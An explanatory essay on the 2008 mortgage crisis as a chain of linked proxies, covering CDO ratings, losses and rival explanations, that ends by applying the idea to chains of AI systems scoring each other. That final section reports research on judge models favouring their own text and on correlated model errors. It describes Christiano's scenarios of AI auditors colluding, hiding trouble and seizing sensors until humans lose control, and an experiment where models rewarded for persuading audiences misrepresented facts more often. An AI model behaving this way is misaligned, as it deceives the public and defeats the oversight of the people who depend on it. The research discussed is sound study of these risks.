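Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, examined private-label mortgage bonds issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the bonds originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime AAA bonds had lost less. Cordell and colleagues traced 727 CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion, and estimated that investors would lose $420 billion, or 65 percent. By March 2011, 71 percent of these losses had occurred. They estimated the rest mostly from market prices and models of the remaining collateral.

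| Security and original rating | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Private-label mortgage bonds, AAA | 2.3% |
| CDOs, senior AAA | 55% |
| CDOs, junior AAA | 80% |
| CDOs, AA | 91% |
| CDOs, A | 93% |
| CDOs, BBB | 91% |

Defaults alone do not easily explain the difference between the first two rows. Most of the AAA mortgage bonds had enough protection to survive even a severe housing crash, so their ratings were wrong mainly about how far their prices could fall and how likely a small loss was, while the AAA ratings on CDOs were wrong about almost everything. This fits Hull and White's judgment of the two kinds of rating and suggests that the worst error in the chain came at the second securitization.

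Senior AAA tranches of CDOs issued in 1999 and 2000 lost 4 percent on average, compared with 76 percent for those issued in 2007. Tranching bonds a second time did much less damage when the bonds came from different industries and the mortgages had been made earlier. But CDOs became concentrated in subprime bonds at the same time as loan quality declined, so we cannot tell from these averages how much each change contributed to the losses.

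A third securitization seems to have added little to losses. A CDO-squared is a CDO whose collateral is mostly other CDOs, and there were 48 of them, worth $31 billion. Cordell and colleagues found that CDO-squareds lost 7 percentage points more than CDOs backed directly by cash bonds, after allowing for the year of issue and some features of the deal. The difference disappeared when they also allowed for the types of collateral. Their estimates for AAA tranches imply that a CDO-squared backed entirely by other CDOs did only about 2 points worse than a CDO backed entirely by subprime bonds, well within the margin of error. CDO tranches below AAA were already losing more than 90 percent, so another securitization could not add much to their losses.

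Repackaging a BBB bond does not make its borrowers more likely to default. Investors who owned the bonds directly would also have lost heavily, but they would have known the bonds were rated BBB. The CDO moved those losses to investors who thought they had bought AAA bonds, and synthetic CDOs exposed more investors to them.

The $420 billion overstates the net cost to the financial system. It counts some losses twice because some CDOs owned parts of others, although this double counting probably adds no more than about $75 billion, the initial value of the CDO tranches that other CDOs held or referenced. The total also leaves out the gains of those who bought protection from synthetic CDOs, which equaled the CDOs' losses on those swaps.

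Even so, the losses were large and fell on vulnerable institutions. MacKenzie cites the International Monetary Fund's October 2008 estimate that CDOs of this kind accounted for $290 billion of $1.4 trillion in expected losses, more than any other category. In NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech reports that financial institutions had written down more than half a trillion dollars by early 2009, over $200 billion of it because of such CDOs.

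### Why the market reacted so late

If a bad measure leads a firm to make bad decisions, competitors with better measures should eventually take its business. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) builds this idea into a general theory of "proxy failure", in which a proxy drifts away from its goal. The paper argues that rewarding a proxy always creates pressure for it to drift, but that it drifts only if nothing in the system holds the pressure back.

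Selection at a higher level is one source of restraint on proxies. A company judges its employees by targets such as sales, but its own survival in the market depends on profit. If the sales target encourages employees to sign up customers who never pay, profit falls, and the company has to fix the target or risk going out of business, even if nobody outside it knows about the target. John and colleagues describe this as a cascade of proxies, in which each level regulates the one below. It differs from the chain of proxies in the mortgage market, where each party passed its output to the next and nobody was in charge of the whole.

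The bank that switched some loan officers to volume pay is an example of a working cascade. It kept its loans, noticed the extra defaults after about a year and ended the scheme. John and colleagues suggest that when proxy failure persists, the restraint from above may be weak. In the mortgage market, lending deteriorated for about six years before investors stopped it.

Part of the reason is that the market also selected lenders on a proxy, quarterly profit. A specialist lender recorded its profit when it sold a loan, and rising house prices kept early defaults low. The lenders that relaxed their standards most could therefore grow fastest and report the best profits, at least for a while, so the market would have favoured them despite their long-run losses.

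Investors also learn very little about rare events from experience. In the worked example with all three errors, the AAA tranche has a 1 in 36 chance of losing money. If the same conditions affect every pool in a given year, and conditions in different years are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that ten years' worth of AAA tranches will all avoid losses. An investor could own thousands of these bonds for a decade without a loss and still be taking about 1,100 times the risk the rating agency had estimated. In reality, conditions carry over from one year to the next, so the investor would learn even less from ten years of results.

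Holders of the tranche with 10 percent subordination would learn much sooner, because they would have only a 7 percent chance of getting through ten such years without a loss. CDOs displaced these investors, so the market lost its most careful buyers, who were also the most likely to get an early warning.

Sceptics had few good ways to bet against mortgage bonds before mid-2005, when the standard swap contract made it easier. The ABX, an index of subprime bonds that investors could trade, followed in January 2006. Such bets might have pushed prices down and warned everyone else, but for a time CDOs took the other side of a great many of them. A synthetic CDO had to sell protection to someone, so a sceptic's bet could help create another AAA bond.

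It is less clear whether a diligent investor could have worked out the risk. Cordell and colleagues call it a myth that the data was unavailable, and say investors could trace nearly every bond in a CDO back to its loans. Hardie and MacKenzie, in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, emphasize the analytical and computational limits on evaluating a CDO. Both points can be true. The average CDO held 137 assets, and if each had been a pool the size of New Century's, an investor would have had about 540,000 loans to examine, many with false or missing information. But an investor needed only simple arithmetic to see that 8 percent losses would destroy BBB bonds, and the Lehman analysis had already cast doubt on whether house prices could rise fast enough.

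The banks that built the CDOs had the data, software and staff to assess the risk, yet several kept the senior slices. After adjusting for deal characteristics, the four dealers whose CDOs did worst were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, and all four took big losses on CDOs themselves. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank had bet against the mortgage market, and their CDOs performed about average. The differences between dealers are mostly small and statistically weak, but they give little support to the idea that the worst deals came from banks that knew the market would fall.

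The market's opinion of the most senior slices changed only when losses were almost unavoidable. Euromoney's *CDOs* quotes an analyst who said in autumn 2007 that, until recent weeks, the market had considered these slices virtually risk-free and write-downs on them unimaginable. By then, house prices had been falling for more than a year and dozens of specialist lenders had failed.

The restraint that John and colleagues describe came too late to correct individual lenders, and it affected the whole market at once. Investors could not tell careful issuers from careless ones, so they stopped funding both. Selection was also weakest at the top of the hierarchy, where governments rescued several of the largest firms because they could not risk letting them fail.

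## Other explanations of the crisis and how they fare

Every party in the chain could have worked from accurate figures and still lost heavily if they all expected house prices to keep rising. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), then economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that this is roughly what happened. In their view, investors had plenty of data, estimated the risks well and were wrong mainly about future house prices. They wanted to refute the story that people in the mortgage business knowingly sold bad loans to investors who didn't understand them.

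The linked-proxies reading doesn't require anyone to have lied, so it is consistent with some of the evidence for this rival explanation. But if investors knew how much they would lose in a falling market, the reading is wrong in a central claim, that errors built up unseen along the chain.

### What investors knew

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of subprime loans from the second half of that year. They considered five paths for house prices and gave each one a probability.

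| House prices over the next few years | Predicted loss on the pool | Lehman's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rising 5 to 11% a year (three scenarios) | 1–6% | 80% |
| Flat ("pessimistic") | 11.1% | 15% |
| Falling 5% a year ("meltdown") | 17.1% | 5% |

Prices then fell further than in Lehman's worst case. By 2012, analysts expected deals backed largely by loans from that period to lose about 22 percent, which is consistent with how Lehman's figures related losses to prices. Lehman had therefore estimated the losses in each scenario well but judged the probabilities of the scenarios poorly. Even its middle scenario had prices rising 5 percent a year, although they had risen by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

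Investors could also examine the loans, because issuers published monthly figures on every loan in a pool. A widely used program called Intex calculated how a given set of losses would affect each tranche. A code on each loan showed whether the lender had verified the borrower's income and assets. Foote and colleagues conclude that investors knowingly bought unverified loans because they expected the rising value of the house to cover the debt.

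Accurate forecasts by market analysts complicate the linked-proxies reading, since the default model that Rajan and colleagues tested had failed badly. The age of the data may explain the difference. Analysts at JPMorgan, whose forecasts were accurate, compared losses on 2003 loans across metropolitan areas. Those loans already reflected weaker screening, which a model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 did not capture. So people in the market had better estimates than the old models, at least for ordinary mortgage pools.

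The published data still had gaps. A code could flag an unverified income but not a second mortgage that the seller had left out. In *Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin (2021) reviews the research on fraud in the crisis and concludes from bond prices that the marginal buyer of AAA bonds was unaware of the fraud and the inflated ratings. Foote and colleagues would answer that such a buyer may not have cared.

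Optimism explains the ratings on CDOs much less convincingly. Lehman expected its meltdown scenario to cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches of subprime deals. An investor who accepted Lehman's probabilities should therefore have seen at least a 1 in 20 chance of disaster for a CDO made from BBB tranches. That is 50 times the five-year default rate of AAA bonds in Moody's records. Cordell and colleagues estimated that BBB tranches became worthless at pool losses of about 8 percent. If so, flat house prices would also have wiped them out, which raises the chance to 1 in 5. An investor who believed the AAA rating had to be far more optimistic than Lehman or fail to connect the two estimates.

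Foote and colleagues accept that the CDO ratings failed, and their explanation resembles MacKenzie's. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans, so they could work out what a nationwide fall in house prices would do even though none had happened recently. CDO analysts looked at past market data, including the price of default insurance on BBB tranches, and assumed that the low correlations they found would continue. Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while UBS was issuing and buying CDOs made from them. Foote and colleagues suggest that the information problem lay "between different floors of the same Wall Street firm". They thereby concede much to the linked-proxies reading, because CDOs did so much of the damage to banks.

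### Selling loans was not new

Foote and colleagues point out that much of the chain was decades old. Mortgage companies were already making loans for sale in the 1950s, and their market share grew from about 20 percent in the 1970s to nearly 60 percent by 1995. By 1990, low- and no-documentation loans made up 30 to 35 percent of the loans that Fannie Mae insured. If selling loans were enough to ruin lending, the crisis should have come much sooner.

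Part of the answer is who bought the loans. In the 1950s, they were typically insurance companies that kept whole loans. From the 1970s, Ginnie Mae, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guaranteed most mortgage bonds. In the private-label market, ratings and CDOs came between the lender and the investors who would bear the losses. Foote and colleagues find no major legal or institutional change in the mortgage market just before the boom, but regulators cut the capital that banks needed for AAA private-label bonds in 2001 and settled the favourable treatment of conduits in 2004.

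Foote and colleagues are more persuasive about loans such as the 2/28. On 2/28 loans from January 2005, the interest rate jumped from 7.5 to 11.4 percent after two years, but missed payments did not jump with it. Loans from January 2007 performed worse, even though market rates had fallen so far by 2009 that the rates on these loans did not rise at all. Of the borrowers who went through foreclosure between 2007 and 2010, 84 percent first fell behind while their payment was the same as at the start. So higher payments were not the main cause of the defaults. Weak screening could explain early defaults, but so could falling house prices, which stop a borrower who loses a job from selling the house for enough to repay the loan.

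Foote and colleagues' theoretical objection is harder to answer. Someone buying a used car with a broken odometer assumes its mileage is high and offers little or walks away. Investors who suspected that lenders were careless should have done the same, as they do in Rajan and colleagues' model, and the market should have shrunk. Instead it grew enormously. Foote and colleagues infer that investors had stopped worrying about borrowers' incomes because they expected rising house prices to cover any losses.

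Investors may also have relied on ratings. A car buyer who trusts an inspector's certificate may not care about the odometer, and many asset managers needed only a rating. Investors accepted slightly lower yields on CDOs with two ratings, so they evidently gave ratings some weight. But most of these investors were professionals, and in 2005 the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the danger of lenders with no stake in risky loans. Their trust in ratings is easier to understand if they also thought house prices would protect them.

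### Who lost money, and what insiders did with their own

Insiders suffered large losses themselves, which is evidence against the explanation that they knowingly passed bad loans to outsiders. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six both owned subprime lenders and securitized the loans. Bear Stearns executives had invested in two of the firm's own hedge funds that reported enormous losses in 2007.

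Some of the biggest winners were outsiders. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, made $15 billion. He and a colleague had noticed that house prices had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, then over 7 percent a year in the next five years. To return to the old trend, prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent.

These facts count heavily against deliberate deceit, but the linked-proxies reading also predicts that firms will trust their own bad numbers. The success of another winner, Michael Burry, gives that reading some support. His fund made almost $1 billion after he read dozens of prospectuses to find the worst pools, work that many investors had left to the rating agencies.

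Foote and colleagues also doubt that a rule making lenders keep 5 percent of the risk would have helped. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007. Under the rule, they would have kept about $40 billion of that and, at a 35 percent loss rate, lost $14 billion. Eight firms each lost more than that on mortgages even without the rule. The comparison slightly understates the rule's potential effect, because a specialist lender with very little capital might have been deterred by a loss that Citigroup could absorb.

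A bank's losses are a poor guide to what its employees believed, since a trader can collect bonuses for years before the losses occur. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, therefore looked at the homes that people in mortgage securitization bought for themselves. They took 400 mid-level managers in the field from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The lawyers matched the managers in age and location.

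Someone who expected a crash should have sold their home, or at least avoided buying a second one or moving to a more expensive one. The table shows how many of these purchases each group made per 100 homeowners.

| Year | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more than either the analysts or the lawyers in all three years and showed little sign of having sold early. After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the 2005 difference is statistically strong relative to the analysts but not the lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts in 2004 and 2005 was larger in Southern California than in New York, although prices had risen much further in Southern California. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the managers' housing portfolios returned 4.5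 percentage points less than the analysts' from 2000 to 2010. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that invested in them.

The managers' average income on mortgage applications also rose, from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But they spent no less relative to their incomes than the other groups did. They might have spent less if they had expected the good years to end.

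The study is good evidence that these managers did not foresee a general housing crash. It doesn't show what they thought of the loans they handled, because a manager could think a pool of subprime loans was terrible and still buy a holiday home. It also can't show whether they bet against housing in other ways. Cheng and colleagues add that bad incentives can distort beliefs, so a manager whose bonus depended on the boom may have sincerely come to believe in it.

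### Which borrowers took on the debt

Economists also disagree about whose borrowing grew. *What Drove the 2003–2006 House Price Boom and Subsequent Collapse?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2018) summarizes the dispute. Mian and Sufi (2009) found that from 2002 to 2005, mortgage lending and house prices grew faster in postal codes where many residents had low credit scores, even though incomes there grew more slowly, which suggests that lenders had relaxed their standards. Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016) found that lending also grew among middle-income and wealthy borrowers, who accounted for a substantial part of the later defaults. This looks more like optimism about house prices among people of all incomes.

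Overstated income could produce some of the second result. Suppose a household that earns $50,000 claims $80,000 on its application. A researcher who sorts borrowers by stated income will put it in a higher group, so some lending to poorer households will look like lending to richer ones. Tax records avoid this problem, but they give only an average for each postal code, and the people who bought homes there may have earned more than their neighbours.

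Griffin and colleagues found a pattern that fits exaggerated incomes on mortgage applications. In postal codes where lenders with a record of misreporting had a large market share, incomes on applications grew faster than incomes on tax returns, and a wider gap was associated with a bigger boom and bust in house prices. The gap had no such relation to prices where these lenders did little business.

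Exaggeration probably does not explain the whole crisis. Other studies that Griffin and colleagues cite found growing debt and many defaults among prime borrowers, and a credit score does not depend on the income a borrower claims. *Crises in the Housing Market* reports that prime borrowers made up a significant share of defaults between 2006 and 2011.

Relaxed lending standards and optimism about house prices are each compatible with either pattern of borrowing, so the dispute does less to settle the cause of the crisis than it might seem to. Lenders can relax their standards for everybody, and one of the studies found that the maximum size of loans grew for all kinds of borrower between 2001 and 2006. Optimism can also produce a boom among poorer borrowers. As Foote and colleagues point out, lenders who expect the house to cover the debt will expand lending most to people they used to refuse.

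### What pushed up house prices from 2003 to 2006

Griffin and colleagues then tested competing explanations of the price boom against each other. (John Griffin also co-wrote the research on ratings shopping and catering.) They used four measures of easy credit and three of speculation from 2002, covering 3,725 postal codes, and checked which ones predicted both the later rise in prices and the fall from 2007 to 2010. They mainly compared postal codes within the same metropolitan area so that differences between regional economies would not distort the results.

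The two best predictors of the rise and fall in house prices were the market share of subprime lenders and the share of lenders with a record of misreporting. Where the share with a record of misreporting was one standard deviation higher, prices rose 2.8 percentage points more in the boom and fell 3.6 points more in the bust. Prices in the average postal code rose 46 percent and then fell 21 percent. None of the speculation measures predicted both the rise and the fall. Purchases by people who did not plan to live in the home predicted only the rise, purchases by out-of-town buyers predicted only the fall, and past price growth predicted neither.

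Lenders might have chosen neighbourhoods where they expected prices to rise. Griffin and colleagues tested this in areas with plenty of land, where builders can meet extra demand. There, the two lending measures predicted more home sales during the boom but no extra price growth, so the lenders do not seem to have been chasing rising prices. The published version, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2021), reaches the same main conclusion.

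However, if everyone in a city expects house prices to rise, prices rise in all of its postal codes, and comparing those postal codes with each other will miss the effect. During the boom, price growth varied about twice as much between metropolitan areas as within them, and past price growth did predict how metropolitan areas differed in the later boom and bust. Griffin and colleagues reply that people should extrapolate from their own neighbourhood as readily as from their city, which is plausible but far from certain. Their results are good evidence that lending practices made the boom and bust worse in some neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence about the cause of the national boom.

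Griffin takes a stronger view. His review draws on more than 80 papers and on legal settlements by 11 banks, and concludes that fraud and conflicts of interest played a major role in the crisis, according to UT Austin's *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020). A chart from the review on the American Economic Association's website shows that prices in California fell by 44.6 percent on average in postal codes where more than 15 percent of lending was fraudulent, and by 5.4 percent where less than 3 percent was. That gap is much larger than the effects within metropolitan areas, so other differences between places probably account for much of it. Griffin discloses a financial interest, since he owns a firm that consults on mortgage fraud and another that is a party to litigation against banks over mortgage securities.

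By his argument, though, false loan files can do more harm than their direct effect on defaults. The misreporting that Piskorski and colleagues measured could have directly raised defaults by only about 5 to 10 percent. But if false information lets people borrow more, they can bid up house prices, and the later fall in prices also hurts neighbours who applied honestly.

### Housing policy, low interest rates and the run

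Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, dissented from its report and blamed government housing policy. He argued that politicians wanted more Americans to own homes and pushed lenders to lower their standards. A 1992 law required that a share of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought be loans to low-income households and to borrowers in low-income and minority neighbourhoods. The two companies also bought 30 to 40 percent of subprime mortgage bonds during most of the boom, including about half of the AAA tranches in many of those years.

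The main objection is timing. Foote and colleagues point out that the government had intervened far more heavily after 1944, when it began to guarantee veterans' mortgages. By the late 1960s, the average down payment on those loans was about 2 percent. Most of the studies they cite found that the 1992 targets had a negligible effect on lending. Fannie and Freddie's bond purchases are harder to dismiss, but they are consistent with the chain of proxies, because the two companies could buy only AAA tranches and so also depended on the ratings.

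Another explanation is low interest rates. Gelain, Lansing and Natvik note that the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate to 1 percent after the 2001 recession and kept it there for over a year. High savings in developing countries may also have lowered American mortgage rates. Mayer, in *Housing, Subprime Mortgages, and Securitization*, estimates that a fall in mortgage rates from 6 to 5 percent could raise house prices by as much as 13.6 percent.

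The best evidence for this view is that prices rose more in Britain and Spain than in the United States, although those countries had few subprime loans and no American-style securitization. But interest rates cannot explain why prices soared in Las Vegas and Phoenix and stayed fairly steady in parts of the South and Midwest. Mayer attributes an appreciable part of the rise up to 2005 to falling rates, and thinks speculation and subprime lending contributed strongly after that.

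The economist Gary Gorton describes the panic as a bank run in which financial firms took the place of depositors. Investment banks borrowed for very short periods and used bonds as collateral. A bank that can borrow $98 against $100 of bonds needs $2 of its own money. If lenders become nervous and will lend only $80, the bank must find another $18 or sell bonds into a falling market.

Conduits' paper and AAA mortgage bonds eventually lost little, which supports the account of the crisis as a run. Foote and colleagues agree that lenders knew somebody was facing huge losses but could not tell who. The run explains how these losses became a general crisis, but not why mortgage lenders made the bad loans or why CDOs lost most of their value. The run also depended on the securitization chain, because AAA ratings had let lenders accept the bonds as collateral without examining them.

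### How optimism and linked proxies worked together

Shared optimism explains the breadth of the boom better than linked proxies do. It can explain why other countries had booms, why Golden West got into trouble even though it kept its loans, and why some securitization managers bought second homes in 2005. If house prices had kept rising, most of the false loan files and generous ratings would have done little visible harm.

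Optimism does not explain why subprime loans performed worse than their files implied from 2001 on, when rising house prices should have helped them. Nor does it explain why the CDOs for which S&P departed furthest from its own model later had the worst downgrades, or why CDOs of BBB tranches got AAA ratings that were inconsistent with even Lehman's fairly optimistic forecast. The chain also helps explain why so many of the losses reached banks that had little capital to absorb them.

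Each also made the other worse. In the earlier example, interviews were worthwhile for lender A because a default cost it $50,000. If lender A expects rising house prices to cut that cost to $10,000, it expects to earn $2,000 on average even on a loan to a borrower with a shaky job. It then has no reason to interview anyone and lends to everyone, as lender B does, even though it has sold no loans. Optimism could therefore explain some of the decline in screening that Rajan and colleagues attribute to securitization.

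Careless lending also supported the optimism. It brought more buyers into the market, which raised prices, and rising prices hid some borrowers' inability to pay. For example, a borrower who owes $200,000 and falls into difficulty can repay in full if the house has risen from $220,000 to $250,000. The lender then records a successful loan, and a model fitted to those records will classify similar borrowers as safe.

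## What the case suggests about AI systems working to linked targets

In the mortgage market, people filled in the forms, argued with the rating analysts and decided which bonds to buy. Language models can now do much of this kind of work, such as writing an application, scoring it and checking the score. Using them this way can produce an AI-mediated metric chain, in which one system's score or document becomes another system's input or target.

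### Applications written and screened by language models

Hiring illustrates how such a chain might work. An applicant asks one language model to write a cover letter, the employer uses another to score it, and a recruiter reads only the highest-scoring letters. If the employer later trains a new screening model on the people it hired, the old scores also shape the new model.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 are suited to it. When a carefully tailored letter takes an evening to write, 60 percent of the suited applicants and 20 percent of the others write one. Suited applicants then account for 43 percent of the 280 careful letters, so a screening model fitted to those applications would learn to favor careful letters. Once a language model writes everyone's letter, all 1,000 are careful and only 20 percent come from suited applicants. The letter no longer indicates who is suited,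 even though nobody has lied. The same thing happened to credit scores when lenders changed how they treated applicants, as the Lucas critique would predict.

The screening model may also favour some writing for reasons unrelated to the job. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models used as evaluators recognize and favour text they generated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar bias that doesn't depend on recognition. They used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge.

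Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They compared some of the ratings with their own and found that the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. They then simulated a market of 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if each employer had ranked applicants at random.

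That comparison exaggerates the problem, because 20 excellent recruiters with the same job description would also reject many of the same people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people are shut out of every job. The résumés also came from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't test how a screening model handles an application that another model wrote to get past it.

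### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, imagined a whole society steered by measures of this kind. He argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure over short periods, because it can try many actions and repeat whatever works. For example, it can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the kind of society Bob wants.

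Christiano expects the gap between these two kinds of goal to widen as machine learning improves. A police force that works to reduce complaints may at first do so by preventing crime, but eventually it reduces them more by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to fix themselves, so they have to automate the repairs too, which means choosing another measure for the repairs to satisfy. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

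In 2021 Christiano wrote a more detailed story that is closer to the mortgage chain. Automated factories sell mostly to other automated factories, and automated auditors value what the factories make. Early on, one factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly by penalizing any audit that later needs correcting, appointing auditors to check the auditors and installing more cameras.

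These repairs work for years, but all of them reward AI systems for preventing reports of trouble. Eventually AI systems also design and maintain the sensors. People can find out whether a factory is making household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, which has also learned to avoid trouble. In the end the AI systems take over the sensors, and the records look perfect while people are dead or have lost all control.

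Christiano did not present either scenario as his central forecast. In the discussion below the 2019 essay, he wrote that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also called the 2021 story fairly unlikely in several respects.

History gives some reason to doubt both scenarios. People often apply a new method too widely, then stop when they see that the results are absurd. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever menu the computer produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

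Tobias Baumann made a related objection in a comment on Christiano's essay. He argued that organizations have always pursued what is easy to measure, and that a more general AI should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not be weak at pursuing such goals, but thought this weakness was the most likely way for things to go wrong with machine learning as it exists. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought that a half-broken world would not last. People with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything.

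Dantzig could also see the vinegar on the list before anyone served it, because his computer only made recommendations. People in Christiano's scenarios lack that advantage. A system gives less warning when it acts on its own or makes mistakes that look reasonable.

The mortgage market partly supports each side. Investors took about six years to react to falling loan quality, but they then abandoned mortgage CDOs. The case is a precedent for a late and very expensive correction, which is much less severe than the permanent loss of control Christiano describes.

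### Models trained to win customers and votes

A single link of such a chain is small enough to test. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models had instructions to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message.

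In one training method, the models learned to imitate the winning messages. In another, called text feedback, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then tested the models on products, candidates and articles not used in training, and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to flag harmful messages. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Harmful behaviour | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
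|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In one post, it changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. The trained models beat the untrained ones in 50.5 to 57.5 percent of contests, depending on the model and the task. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

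The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from a model trained by imitation with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from a model trained with text feedback. Most of the harmful behaviours were also rare to begin with, so a large relative increase can mean a few more harmful messages in a thousand.

Deception doesn't always seem to explain the wins. After Qwen was trained by imitation to sell, its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, but it won only 50.08 percent of contests against the version without that training. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore be a side effect of the extra training. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The experiment is fair evidence that rewarding a model for winning can make it less honest, but not that this always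 happens.

El and Zou's experiment was itself a short metric chain. GPT-4o-mini's choices stood in for customers' choices, and GPT-4o's flags stood in for a judgment about honesty. People checked a sample of each, which was sensible because two models from the same company might miss the same falsehoods.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check on the first only if it makes different mistakes. Similarly, a CDO of BBB tranches deserved an AAA rating only if the pools behind it were unlikely to fail together.

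Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

Three studies from 2026 found similar shared errors in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, compared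 with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, which covers rough numerical estimates, the correlation between different models was 0.59. At that level, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

However, some pairs of models are only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which had models judge other models' answers, the error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one.

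So using models from different companies is a poor guarantee of independence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested this by replacing an auditor model with one from another developer, and the two stages shared just as many errors as before. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one helped more.

Measuring models in pairs can also miss the worst case, in which all of them are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. On every question, either exactly one of them is wrong or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Any two models are then both wrong on a quarter of the questions, the same rate as for independent models. But all three are also wrong on a quarter of the questions, twice the rate for independent models.

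Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such joint failures among 67 language models from 21 providers. Chen used essentially the same one-factor model that analysts used for mortgage pools, with language models in place of borrowers and question difficulty in place of the housing market. Once fitted to the correlation between the language models, it predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1 percent of a set of mathematics problems, but they all failed on 5.2 percent. A version that fitted each pair of language models separately predicted only 2.3 percent. Chen notes the similarity to CDOs, where the correlation that explained ordinary losses was too low to explain extreme ones.

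The 5.2 percent comes from 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 percent. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so a few faulty problems could account for part of the excess.

A more basic dispute concerns what shared errors mean. Suppose two models each get 80 percent of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 percent. But suppose half the questions are easy enough that neither model misses them, and each model misses 40 percent of the rest. Both will then be wrong on 8 percent of all questions, even if the models have nothing in common except the test.

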